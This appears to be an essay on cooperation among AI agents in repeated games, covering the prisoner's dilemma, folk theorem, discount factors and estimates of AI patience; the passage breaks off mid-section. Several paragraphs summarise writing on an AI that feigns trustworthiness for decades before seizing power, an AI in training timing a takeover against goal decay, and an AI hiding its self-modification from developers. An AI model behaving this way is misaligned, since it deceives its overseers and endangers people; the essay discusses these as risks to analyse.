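# Cooperation among AI agents in repeated games: patience, commitment and whether people are protected

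## The claim to be judged and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Much of it concerns cooperation and why it so often fails between parties who would all gain from it. Repetition is one standard remedy. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to behave well, because behaving badly now can leave them worse off later.

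Researchers now apply the same theory to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and choose their own actions. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field on the subject and described a cooperation problem as one where agents could improve their joint welfare but find it hard to do so. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) expect such problems to become more common and their stakes to rise as AI controls more of the world. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in a very short time and trading algorithms played a major part.

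Some writers expect AI agents to be better at cooperating than people are. From there it is a short step to a hopeful claim about the planet, which has three links:

1. Agents that care enough about the future, and can see what the others are doing, can keep up cooperation that would fail in a single meeting.
2. AI agents will be unusually patient, and unusually able to commit themselves, that is, to bind themselves in advance in a way others can check.
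3. Their cooperation will therefore restrain harms, such as damage to the climate, that no single producer has a reason to restrain.

Game theorists have proved that patient, well-informed agents can sustain cooperation. The main result, the folk theorem, is roughly that patient enough players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could force on it. Nobody disputes the theorem, so the task is to check whether its conditions hold.

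The prediction about AI agents is much less secure. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an advanced AI may be "functionally immortal" and so care little about the passage of decades. He means this as a warning that a hostile AI could wait. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä suggests that AI systems much better than people at making credible promises could avoid some familiar failures of human diplomacy, though she also gives reasons why they might not be better at it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, says AIs are likely to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for instance by merging their goals into one. But a later post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, calls this "a common assumption"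 and finds little to justify it.

Conitzer and Oesterheld think AI may help with climate change and other environmental problems, perhaps through better monitoring. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines in more detail how AI agents could negotiate over pollution in real time. For example, a delivery truck's agent might see a price for emitting diesel fumes on a street where a child with asthma lives, and either pay the residents or take another route.

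Even if all three links hold, the cooperation might protect only those who are party to it, rather than people in general. In Krier's picture, people are parties because each resident has an agent to bargain for them. If the AI agents act for firms or for themselves, most people are outsiders who are affected by the agreement but have no part in making or enforcing it. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, but as Dafoe and colleagues point out, it can harm those it leaves out.

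The traits in the claim do not settle the matter either way. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a very powerful AI with a long time horizon and a stake in what people produce would have its own reasons not to treat them too badly, although people would still be worse off than if they could punish it. Patience would therefore give people some protection. The power to commit looks more mixed in its effects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) presents it as a natural remedy for distrust among AI agents, but also as a possible way for an agent to shift risks or costs on to others.

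### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker later added, about two suspects who must separately decide whether to testify against each other.

The game has two players. A player is whoever makes the choice and receives the payoff. For AI, that may be a model, a running copy of it, or the firm that deploys it. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are the payoffs, with player A's first.

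| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and since the game is symmetric, the same is true of B. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

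Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by being the only one to switch. It need not be good for anyone. If both players defect and A alone switches to cooperation, A's payoff drops from 1 to 0, so A has no reason to switch. If both cooperate and A alone switches to defection, A's payoff rises from 2 to 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

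Dafoe and colleagues explain that talking isn't enough to get the players to cooperate, because both already know everything relevant about the game and each still gains by defecting after any promise it has made. A binding conditional promise would help. Suppose A can commit itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. This works even if the two never meet again, which is why the claim about AI agents relies on commitment as well as patience.

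Even well-built AI agents may be selfish enough to get into this kind of trouble, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld suggests. Two AI agents together provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as the worse part. People care only about the quality of the service, but they are not players. Each agent's goal differs slightly from theirs, because it cares about that quality but also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower of the two levels, or 2 if they tie.

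If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. But an agent that alone drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. Once both are at 6, each has the same reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, so people get a service of quality 0 even though the agents' goals mostly match their own. A bonus of 4 is not tiny on a seven-point scale, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that with more quality levels, the agents' goals can be arbitrarily close to the human goal and quality still collapses.

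In that example, people outside the game suffer because the agents fail to cooperate, so better cooperation would protect those people too. The hopeful claim about the planet assumes that environmental harm works the same way.

### Playing the same game again

In a repeated game, the same players play one game, called the stage game, over and over. The payoffs in each round stay the same, but a player can now make its behaviour depend on what has happened so far. For example, B can cooperate until A defects. A then has to weigh the one extra point it would gain by defecting now (3 instead of 2) against what it could lose in later rounds.

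RAND tested this almost immediately. The economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams played a hundred rounds and often cooperated.

The argument for cooperation works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so both defect. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, defecting in the second-to-last round carries no penalty either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so perfectly rational players never cooperate.

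It also matters how much weight a player gives to what comes later. The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, a point in the round after that is worth 0.81, and so on. A player who expects to get 2 in every round for ever values that prospect at

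2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

This comes to 20 for δ = 0.9 but only 4 for δ = 0.5, so the impatient player has far less to lose if cooperation breaks down.

The discount factor combines time preference, or how much a player minds waiting, with the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose an AI agent doesn't mind waiting but has a one in ten chance of being replaced by its owner after each round. If it cares only about the rounds it will play itself, its discount factor is 0.9, the same as that of an agent that is certain to continue but values a payoff 10% less for each round it has to wait. An agent that never ages can still have a low discount factor if it is likely to be switched off or to lose contact with its partners.

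In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, the designers usually choose δ, the weight the agent gives to future rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that whether cooperation is an equilibrium between such agents is "decided by the discount factor in the configuration file", and adds that researchers routinely overlook this. When AI agents defect in an experiment, the result may reflect that setting more than the learning method.

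### Ten producers and a shared harm

Damage to the planet usually involves many parties who fail to provide a public good, which is something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it. Clean air is the usual example, because a firm that pays to cut its emissions can't keep the cleaner air from those that pay nothing. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* describes the general pattern, in which intelligent agents each act sensibly in their own interest and together produce an outcome that none of them wants.

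Conitzer and Oesterheld give another example of a prisoner's dilemma, this time between two AI-managed charitable funds. Each fund has $10,000 to give away. It values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund gives it, and a dollar it spends itself on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, the outcome is worth 40,000 units to each fund. If both clean their streets, it is worth 30,000 to each. If only one gives to the climate, the outcome is worth 20,000 to that fund and 50,000 to the other.

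The next example has ten AI-run firms. In every round, each firm decides whether to restrain some harm it does to the planet. Restraint costs the firm 4 and gives a benefit of 1 to each of the ten firms, itself included. So a firm's payoff in a round is the number of firms that restrain, minus 4 if it is one of them.

| How many of the other nine restrain | Payoff if this firm restrains | Payoff if it does not |
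|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |

If all ten firms restrain, each gets 6. If none do, each gets 0. If nine restrain and one doesn't, the one that doesn't gets 9. Whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 3 if it does not restrain, because restraint costs it 4 and returns only 1 of the benefit to it. Yet each act of restraint produces 10 units of benefit across the group for a cost of 4, so the group loses a net 6 whenever a firm does not restrain. In a single round no firm restrains, however clever the AI that runs it.

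Among other simplifications, the example assumes that the firms are all the same size, that restraint is all or nothing, and that damage doesn't build up from one round to the next, though real damage often does. But the ten self-interested firms would still all gain from an agreement that each is tempted to break, and the hopeful claim depends on that feature.

People also benefit when the firms restrain themselves, but they are not players, and the table does not include their benefit. If each firm's restraint were worth 50 to the people who live nearby, restraint would be far more valuable overall, but no firm's decision would change. The firms have a reason to agree only because they get some of the benefit. If the harm fell on people alone, ten firms that all restrained themselves would each lose 4 a round, and even perfectly patient and trustworthy firms would have no reason to agree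 to restrain themselves.

Human welfare can be the public good. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a model in which each AI chooses how much of its resources to give to people, and people receive the sum. An AI that cares about human welfare benefits from the whole sum but gives up only what it contributes. Each AI can therefore have a reason to let the others give, even when all of them care about human welfare.

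To judge the claim, we first calculate how patient the ten firms would have to be, then estimate how patient AI agents are in practice. Next we consider whether the others would notice a cheat and trace it, and whether the agents can bind themselves. We then check the theory against experiments with real AI agents. If cooperation still looks possible, we work out which agreement the agents would reach, who would gain most from it, who would lose, and whether rules that AIs keep among themselves would cover people. Finally, we apply this analysis to the case of a habitable planet.

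## Step 1: Calculate how patient the agents must be

Cheating on an agreement brings a gain now and a loss later, so whether it benefits a player depends on how much weight that player gives to later rounds. The simplest way to find the minimum weight needed for cooperation is to assume that the other player uses grim trigger, which means cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. No punishment in the prisoner's dilemma is harsher, so a player too impatient to cooperate under that threat won't cooperate under a milder one.

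### The grim-trigger condition

Let T be the payoff to a player who defects alone, R the payoff to each when both cooperate, and P the payoff to each when both defect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1.

Suppose B plays grim trigger. If A always cooperates, it gets R in every round, which is worth R / (1 − δ). If A defects, it gets T once. B then defects for ever, A's best reply is to do the same, and A gets P in every later round. That is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). So A has no reason to defect as long as

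R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

A could also cooperate for a while and defect later, but it faces the same remaining game in every round, so the comparison does not change.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2. With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12. With δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.3 and defecting about 3.7, so A defects.

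In the ten-producer example, every firm under grim trigger restrains itself until one firm fails to, and after that no firm restrains itself again. Here R = 6, T = 9 and P = 0, so the threshold is 3/9, or 1/3. A firm that cheats gains 3 in that round and loses 6 in every later round.

How easily a firm passes this test depends on how long the others take to respond, because that is how long a round lasts. If a round lasts a year, a firm passes even if it values next year's profit at only 34% of this year's. A firm that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of 0.9 if the others take a year to respond, but only about 0.35 if they take ten.

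The threshold also depends heavily on the payoffs. If restraint cost each firm 9 instead of 4, all ten would still gain 1 each from an agreement, but the threshold would rise to 8/9. In his Nobel lecture *War and Peace* (2005), the game theorist Robert Aumann gave an example with a similarly large temptation. Each year Rowena decides whether she and Colin get $10 each, or she gets $100 and he gets $1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to cancel the division, which leaves both with nothing. Colin can threaten to cancel every later division if Rowena ever chooses the $100. The formula gives a threshold of (100 − 10) / (100 − 0) = 0.9. As Aumann points out, the threat fails if Rowena values a dollar next year at less than 90 cents today.

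Patient players don't need to punish for ever. Suppose that after one firm cheats, all ten abandon restraint for one round and then return to the agreement. The cheating firm gains 3 and loses 6δ, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 1/2. With two rounds of punishment, a δ of about 0.37 is enough, which is close to the 1/3 needed with grim trigger. A short punishment does much less damage if a firm defects by accident, or if the others wrongly believe that it has defected, which Step 3 covers. It's also better for the people living near the firms, who suffer the full harm for as long as the punishment lasts.

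### The folk theorem

The folk theorem extends this reasoning from full cooperation to almost any pattern of play. It relies on each player's minmax payoff, which is what the player gets when all the others act to keep its payoff as low as possible and it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because the worst B can do to A is defect, and A's best reply is to defect as well. In the ten-producer example it is 0.

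Punishers may need to be unpredictable to push a player down that far. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (2005), a textbook chapter by Rasmusen, gives a game in which the victim can get 1 if it knows which of two moves the punisher will make. If the punisher picks each move at random with equal probability, the victim can't do better than 0.

No equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax payoff on average, because the player could do better by choosing its best response in each round. The folk theorem is roughly the converse. Any average payoffs that the players could jointly produce, and that give each player more than its minmax payoff, are the payoffs of some equilibrium of the repeated game if the players are patient enough.

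For instance, suppose B cooperates in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, while A defects in four rounds out of ten. A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. B gets a bad deal, but 1.2 is more than 1, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this arrangement.

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew its earliest version in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. The proof is short. The players follow an agreed pattern, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. If δ is close enough to 1, the loss from this punishment outweighs any one-off gain from departing.

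But the threat may not be believable. Colin gets nothing for as long as he punishes Rowena, so if she is greedy anyway, he would do better to take his $1 than to carry out the threat. Game theorists therefore prefer a stricter standard, Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, which requires that it be in each player's interest to carry out their threats when the time comes.

Friedman, in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), avoided the problem by using a milder punishment. After any departure, everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game. No player gains by departing from that equilibrium alone, so the threat is believable. The resulting theorem is weaker because it covers only payoffs that are better for everyone than some equilibrium of the stage game. It is no weaker for the prisoner's dilemma and the ten firms, because universal defection is such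 an equilibrium and gives every player its minmax payoff.

In other games, punishing hurts the punisher, so players need a reason to do it. In 1976, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed that players who don't discount the future at all can solve this by punishing anyone who fails to punish. Aumann compares this to the reason people don't bribe policemen. The driver is afraid that the policeman will report the bribe. The policeman is afraid that if he takes it, the driver will report him to avoid getting in trouble for keeping quiet.

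This chain of threats can break down once players discount the future even slightly, as Fudenberg and Maskin showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). In their example, the punisher loses more than the victim. To make the punisher punish, the others must threaten a larger loss, then a still larger one to enforce that threat, and so on. But a player who discounts the future has only a finite amount to lose, so the threats can't keep growing.

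Their solution for three or more players adds a reward:

1. Everyone follows the agreed pattern of play.
2. If a player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to wipe out its gain.
3. The players then move to a new pattern that gives each of the punishers a small permanent bonus, but gives none to the player they punished.

If anyone departs from step 2 or 3, step 2 starts again with that player as the target. A player who refuses to punish avoids a temporary loss but gives up a permanent bonus, so a sufficiently patient player is better off punishing. A player who resists its own punishment only prolongs it.

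The method works only if the players can reward the punishers without equally rewarding the culprit. Fudenberg and Maskin call this condition "full dimensionality" and give an example where it fails. Three players each choose one of two options, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are. Whatever the three plan, at least one of them can get 1/4 or more in the current round, and the others can't reduce that player's later payoffs without reducing their own by the same amount.

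The theorem doesn't need this condition when there are two players. Each holds the other to its minmax payoff for a set time, and then they return to the agreed pattern. The ten firms meet the condition. Rasmusen notes that a prisoner's dilemma with many players meets it if a lone defector gets more than the players who cooperate.

All these proofs assume that following a strategy is free. Muhammad and Joseph, in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026), model each strategy as a simple machine and charge the player for each of its internal states. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. If the other player never defects, the punishing state is never used, so a player can avoid its cost by dropping it. But if both players drop it, nothing deters defection. Muhammad and Joseph prove that any cost, however small, rules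 out some of the payoffs players could otherwise sustain. The cost of remembering who cheated is probably trivial next to the profits of the ten firms, so the result seems more important for small, frequent dealings between agents.

### Known and unknown endings

As we saw above, if everyone knows which round is last, cooperation unravels backwards from that round. Patience doesn't prevent this, because the argument holds even for firms with δ = 1, which care about the last round as much as the first.

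An uncertain ending doesn't always solve the problem. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that has the same chance of ending after every round from one that will end at an unknown time before a fixed date. If the chance is one in ten after every round, the players can always expect ten more rounds, counting the current one, even in round 1,000. They never reach a round in which they have nothing left to lose. But if everyone knows that the game will be over by round 1,000 at the latest, nobody will cooperate in round 1,000, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in round 999, and so on back to the first round. An AI agent that its owner might replace at any time can therefore cooperate, while one with a firm retirement date may not be able to.

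This argument is fragile, however, because it requires each player to be certain that the other is perfectly rational. Fudenberg and Maskin consider a long game with a known ending, in which each player thinks there is a small probability that the other is "crazy", for instance by playing grim trigger regardless of the end date. Rational players then have a reason to cooperate in the early rounds, to avoid provoking a partner who might be crazy, and a reason to act as if they were crazy themselves. If the game is long enough, even a very small probability of the right kind of craziness restores approximately the full range of outcomes in the folk theorem. AI agents that could verify each other's reasoning would lose this helpful doubt, but they might then be able to use the commitments discussed in Step 4.

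*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gets cooperation in a game with a known ending by changing the definition of equilibrium. Each player picks a single probability of following grim trigger and has to use it in every round. Full cooperation is then stable over H rounds if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). With the payoffs used here, three rounds are enough. But the definition doesn't allow a player to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which is the plan that starts the unravelling. The result is therefore relevant only to agents that can't make such a plan.

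Experiments with people partly support the standard theory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2004), Dal Bó found that people playing prisoner's dilemmas cooperated more when the ending was random than when it was known. But Lugovskyy and colleagues got a different result when they studied contributions to a public good, which is closer to the ten-producer example. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), people in that study did not contribute more when the ending was random, although their contributions fell less steeply between the first round and the last.

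### When cooperating is the safer bet

The grim-trigger condition determines when A should cooperate if A is sure that B is playing grim trigger. In practice, A might worry that B will defect instead. Suppose δ = 0.6, which is above the threshold of 1/2. The table gives A's payoff over the whole game.

| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 5 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
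| **A always defects** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium here, but a cautious player has good reason to avoid it. If A is sure that B will cooperate, A should cooperate too and get 5. If A thinks B is equally likely to cooperate or defect, however, always defecting is better on average.

Let S be the payoff to a player who cooperates alone, which is 0 in this game. At even odds, grim trigger is at least as good as always defecting when R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), that is, when

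δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S).

For the prisoner's dilemma here, this gives a threshold of 2/3. Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" above this threshold. More patience reduces how much A has to trust B. At δ = 2/3, A needs to think there is at least a 1/2 chance that B will play grim trigger, but at δ = 0.9 a 1/9 chance is enough.

The risk-based threshold predicts human behaviour better than the grim-trigger condition does. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), had 266 students play dozens of repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with changing partners and random endings. The researchers varied the payoff from mutual cooperation and the chance of another round. These are the rates at which experienced students cooperated in the first round:

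| Is cooperation an equilibrium? | Is it also the safer bet? | Students who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | about 6% |
| Yes | No | 22% |
| Yes | Yes | 71% |

Even when cooperation was the safer choice, it became less common with experience in three of the nine sessions. Students cooperated most reliably when conditions were well above the threshold. In the most favourable setting, with a 3/4 chance of another round and the highest payoff from cooperating, they cooperated in 85% of first rounds.

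The grim-trigger condition does worse because it leaves out S. The later survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, which pools results from 15 papers and 2,415 people, includes two settings that show how much S matters. Both have a 3/4 chance of another round and a grim-trigger threshold of 1/2. In one, the payoffs are equivalent to those used here, and about 61% of people followed either grim trigger or tit for tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move). In the other, a player who cooperates alone loses eight times as much, which raises the risk-based threshold to 0.9, and hardly anyone cooperated.

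People respond more strongly to the chance of another round as they gain experience with repeated games. From the same data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first repeated game people play and by 61 points in the fifteenth.

Some evidence suggests that learning algorithms also follow the risk-based threshold. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues chose payoffs that put the grim-trigger threshold at 0.375 and the risk-based one at about 0.583. They then trained an algorithm to earn as much as it could against imitations of human players. The algorithm never cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 0.4 or 0.55, and always did when it was 0.85. People playing against each other were much less consistent, and cooperated 47% of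 the time even below the risk-based threshold. The algorithm's behaviour clearly doesn't fit the grim-trigger threshold, but with only three settings, any cut-off between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit as well as 0.583. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives a more general reason to expect this pattern. When agents learn separately and with some randomness, they tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium even if another would give them all higher payoffs.

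The threshold may differ if agents can communicate before choosing their strategies. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a different threshold for this case and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

For the ten firms, the safer bet depends on how each firm thinks about the other nine. If a firm treats them as a bloc, equally likely to all play grim trigger or all refuse to restrain themselves, the formula applies with S = −3 and the threshold is 1/2. But if the firm gives each of the nine an independent 1/2 chance of playing grim trigger, the chance that all nine do so is 1 in 512, and a single refusal ends the cooperation. The firm would be giving up 3 in the first round for a 1 in 512 chance of getting 6 in every later round, which is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.996. Even with δ = 0.9, cooperating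 is worthwhile only if the firm thinks each of the others is at least about 73% likely to play grim trigger.

So it may matter a great deal whether the same AI model runs all ten firms, since copies of one model will probably make the same choice. The firms could also agree to tolerate one or two refusals. That would make cooperation less risky, but one or two firms could then refuse without losing anything.

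### Cooperation is one equilibrium among many

However patient the ten firms are, even with a δ of 0.999, it is still an equilibrium for none of them ever to restrain itself. If the other nine will do harm in every round whatever happens, a firm that restrains itself loses 3 each round. Rasmusen remarks that eternal cooperation is a perfect equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that "so is practically anything else".

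Some of the other equilibria are lopsided. Suppose a fixed group of firms restrains itself as long as every member does, while the remaining firms never restrain themselves. The grim-trigger formula gives the patience the group's members need.

| Firms that restrain | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the rest | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | (none) | 0.33 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 0.38 |
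| 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 |

An agreement among fewer than five firms gains its members nothing. With exactly five, each member gets 1 a round while each firm outside the agreement gets 5, and half of the harm continues. No member can gain by leaving, because the other four would then abandon the agreement too and it would get 0.

Impatient firms couldn't sustain that arrangement. If δ is 0.35, the only agreement that holds is the one in which all ten firms restrain themselves. If δ is 0.9, all six agreements hold, so extra patience lets half the firms keep doing harm at the expense of the other half. Step 6 covers which of these agreements AI agents would be likely to reach.

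## Step 2: Estimate how patient AI agents are

In the ten-producer example, a firm facing grim trigger needs a δ of at least 1/3 to cooperate, and considerably more if it doubts that the other nine will. Whether AI agents reach that level depends on how much they mind waiting, how long they last and how quickly others respond to them.

### What goes into δ

Three quantities determine δ:

- r is the discount rate, or how fast a payoff loses value to the agent, per year, just because it comes later.
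- q is the replacement rate, or how many times a year, on average, something ends the agent's part in the game. An agent that lasts six months on average has a q of 2.
- t is the length of a round in years, which is the time the others take to respond.

Over one round, waiting multiplies the value of a payoff by exp(−rt), and the agent has a chance of exp(−qt) of still being in the game at the end. Multiplying the two gives

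δ = exp(−(r + q)t).

The formula assumes that the risk of replacement is the same at every moment, so it doesn't cover an agent with a known retirement date.

Here are the results for an agent that discounts at 5% a year.

| Length of a round | δ if the agent lasts six months on average | δ if nothing ever replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.994 | 0.9999 |
| One month | 0.84 | 0.996 |
| Three months | 0.60 | 0.99 |
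| One year | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Ten years | almost 0 | 0.61 |

The short-lived agent easily passes the grim-trigger test for the ten firms when rounds are daily, but fails badly when they are yearly. The break-even round length is about six months.

Time preference hardly affects the short-lived agent's δ. If the agent didn't mind waiting at all, its δ for yearly rounds would rise only from 0.129 to 0.135. So anyone arguing that AI agents are patient has to show that they will last, or that they care about what happens after they are gone.

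### Why AI agents might be patient

Yampolskiy warns that because software doesn't age, a hostile AI could spend decades gaining trust and working its way into power grids, hospitals, banks and supply chains. It would move openly only when people depended on it too much to resist. He adds that biologists and economists often treat the ability to delay gratification as a sign of intelligence.

This is a reason to think r could be low, but the plan works only if q is also close to zero, because the AI has to survive those decades with its goals intact. This kind of patience also doesn't sustain cooperation indefinitely, because the AI in this scenario behaves well only while others can punish it. Once punishment can no longer hurt it, the threat of punishment won't deter it, however high δ is.

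An agent's goals can also make it patient. If it wants a particular forest to be standing in 2100, it has no reason to prefer progress this year to equal progress next year. Developers have a commercial reason to build agents that care about longer-term results, since customers want agents that can run long projects. But an agent can care about next year's profits without caring about the next century.

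Software can also respond within seconds, which makes t very small. Shorter rounds shrink the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same while δ rises. But the others can't respond to cheating they haven't noticed. If the ten firms can measure each other's emissions only once a year, a round lasts a year, however fast their software is. Step 3 looks at how quickly they could detect cheating.

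Markets may favour patience too. The economist Robert Becker proved in 1980 that in a simple model economy, where households differ in patience and can't borrow against future wages, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital. Patient owners gain share because they spend less and reinvest more. In one standard model, an owner spends a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. If two such owners start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one discounts at 2% a year and the other at 5%, the patient owner has 57% of their combined wealth after ten years and 95% after a century.

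Markets reward accurate beliefs as well as patience. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that an impatient trader who forecasts well can outlast a patient one who forecasts badly. Their result assumes that traders can insure against every possible event. Market selection is less dependable when they can't.

This process will probably do little to make AI agents patient soon. It selects among owners, and most AI agents own nothing. It also works on the scale of a century, while new AI models come out every few months. If AI agents come to manage a lot of wealth, though, markets would favour owners who set their agents to be patient.

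### Why they might not be

The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*) and the next version five months later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). A launch doesn't remove the older model at once, so an average life of six months may be too short. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), which tests how language models make economic decisions, had to leave Gemini 1.5 Pro out of one test because Google had already withdrawn it. The oldest models in the study came out in May 2024, so Gemini 1.5 Pro probably lasted a year or two. With yearly rounds and 5% discounting, an average life of one year gives a δ of 0.35, just above the ten firms' threshold of 1/3, and two years gives 0.58.

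An AI can also lose its goals without being replaced. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that wants to seize power but is still in training. Training might change its goal, or its developers might drop the model for unrelated reasons. The post suggests that such an AI would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances of success improve, and might act early, while it was still fairly weak. The post guesses that training threatens the AI's plans more than cancellation does, but gives no figures for either. One commenter doubts that AIs will have fixed goals at all, in which case they wouldn't worry much about losing them.

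Users and designers can make an agent impatient on purpose. An agent whose job ends on Friday may have no reason to care about Saturday. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, another forum post, proposes giving an AI a date after which nothing matters to it, so that it has nothing to gain from a long deception. That might help against the AI that Yampolskiy fears. But if the ten firms' agents all had the same known cut-off date, their cooperation could unravel, so this measure would remove some of the patience that the hopeful claim relies on.

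Even a patient agent may not keep to its own plans. With the discounting used so far, the relative weight of two future rounds stays the same as they get closer. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out that almost no other form of discounting has this property, and that rationality doesn't require it. In their example, an agent divides the value of a payoff by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, the agent prefers 30 on Wednesday (worth 10) to 16 on Tuesday (worth 8). On Tuesday, it prefers the 16, because the 30 is now worth only 15.

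Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and it could disrupt an agreement among the ten firms. Suppose the firms punish cheating by abandoning restraint for one round, and one firm gives a weight of 1/3 to the next round and 1/5 to the round after that. If it cheats now, it gains 3 and loses 6 × 1/3 = 2, so it cheats. If it cheated in the next round instead, it would gain 3 × 1/3 = 1 and lose 6 × 1/5 = 1.2, so it plans not to. But at its next opportunity, it faces the same choice as today and cheats again. Two rounds of punishment would be enough to stop it, since the loss would rise to 2 + 1.2 = 3.2.

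Miller and Yampolskiy expect this kind of inconsistency in any AI whose preferences emerge unpredictably from training, and think it could also arise in one that copies human preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) provides some evidence for it, reporting that a hyperbolic curve closely fits the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o and that such curves fit larger models better.

An AI that could rewrite its preferences might fix the problem by locking in its current weights. But Miller and Yampolskiy note that its developers might prevent this, or that it might hold off to avoid revealing that it can change itself. They also describe an exception that matters for the ten firms, in which an agent can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate. Such an agent will discount money at that rate, so it will be consistent about money whatever its other preferences.

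### What language models choose when offered money

Researchers estimate r by asking language models to choose between money now and more money later. Fish and colleagues had 16 models choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the larger sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options half the time. They found the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices.

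The discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all but two were below 8%. If the models were never replaced, these rates would give a δ between 0.89 and 0.96 for yearly rounds, which is more than enough for the ten firms. Most models were fairly consistent, and adding a user's name to the question made almost no difference.

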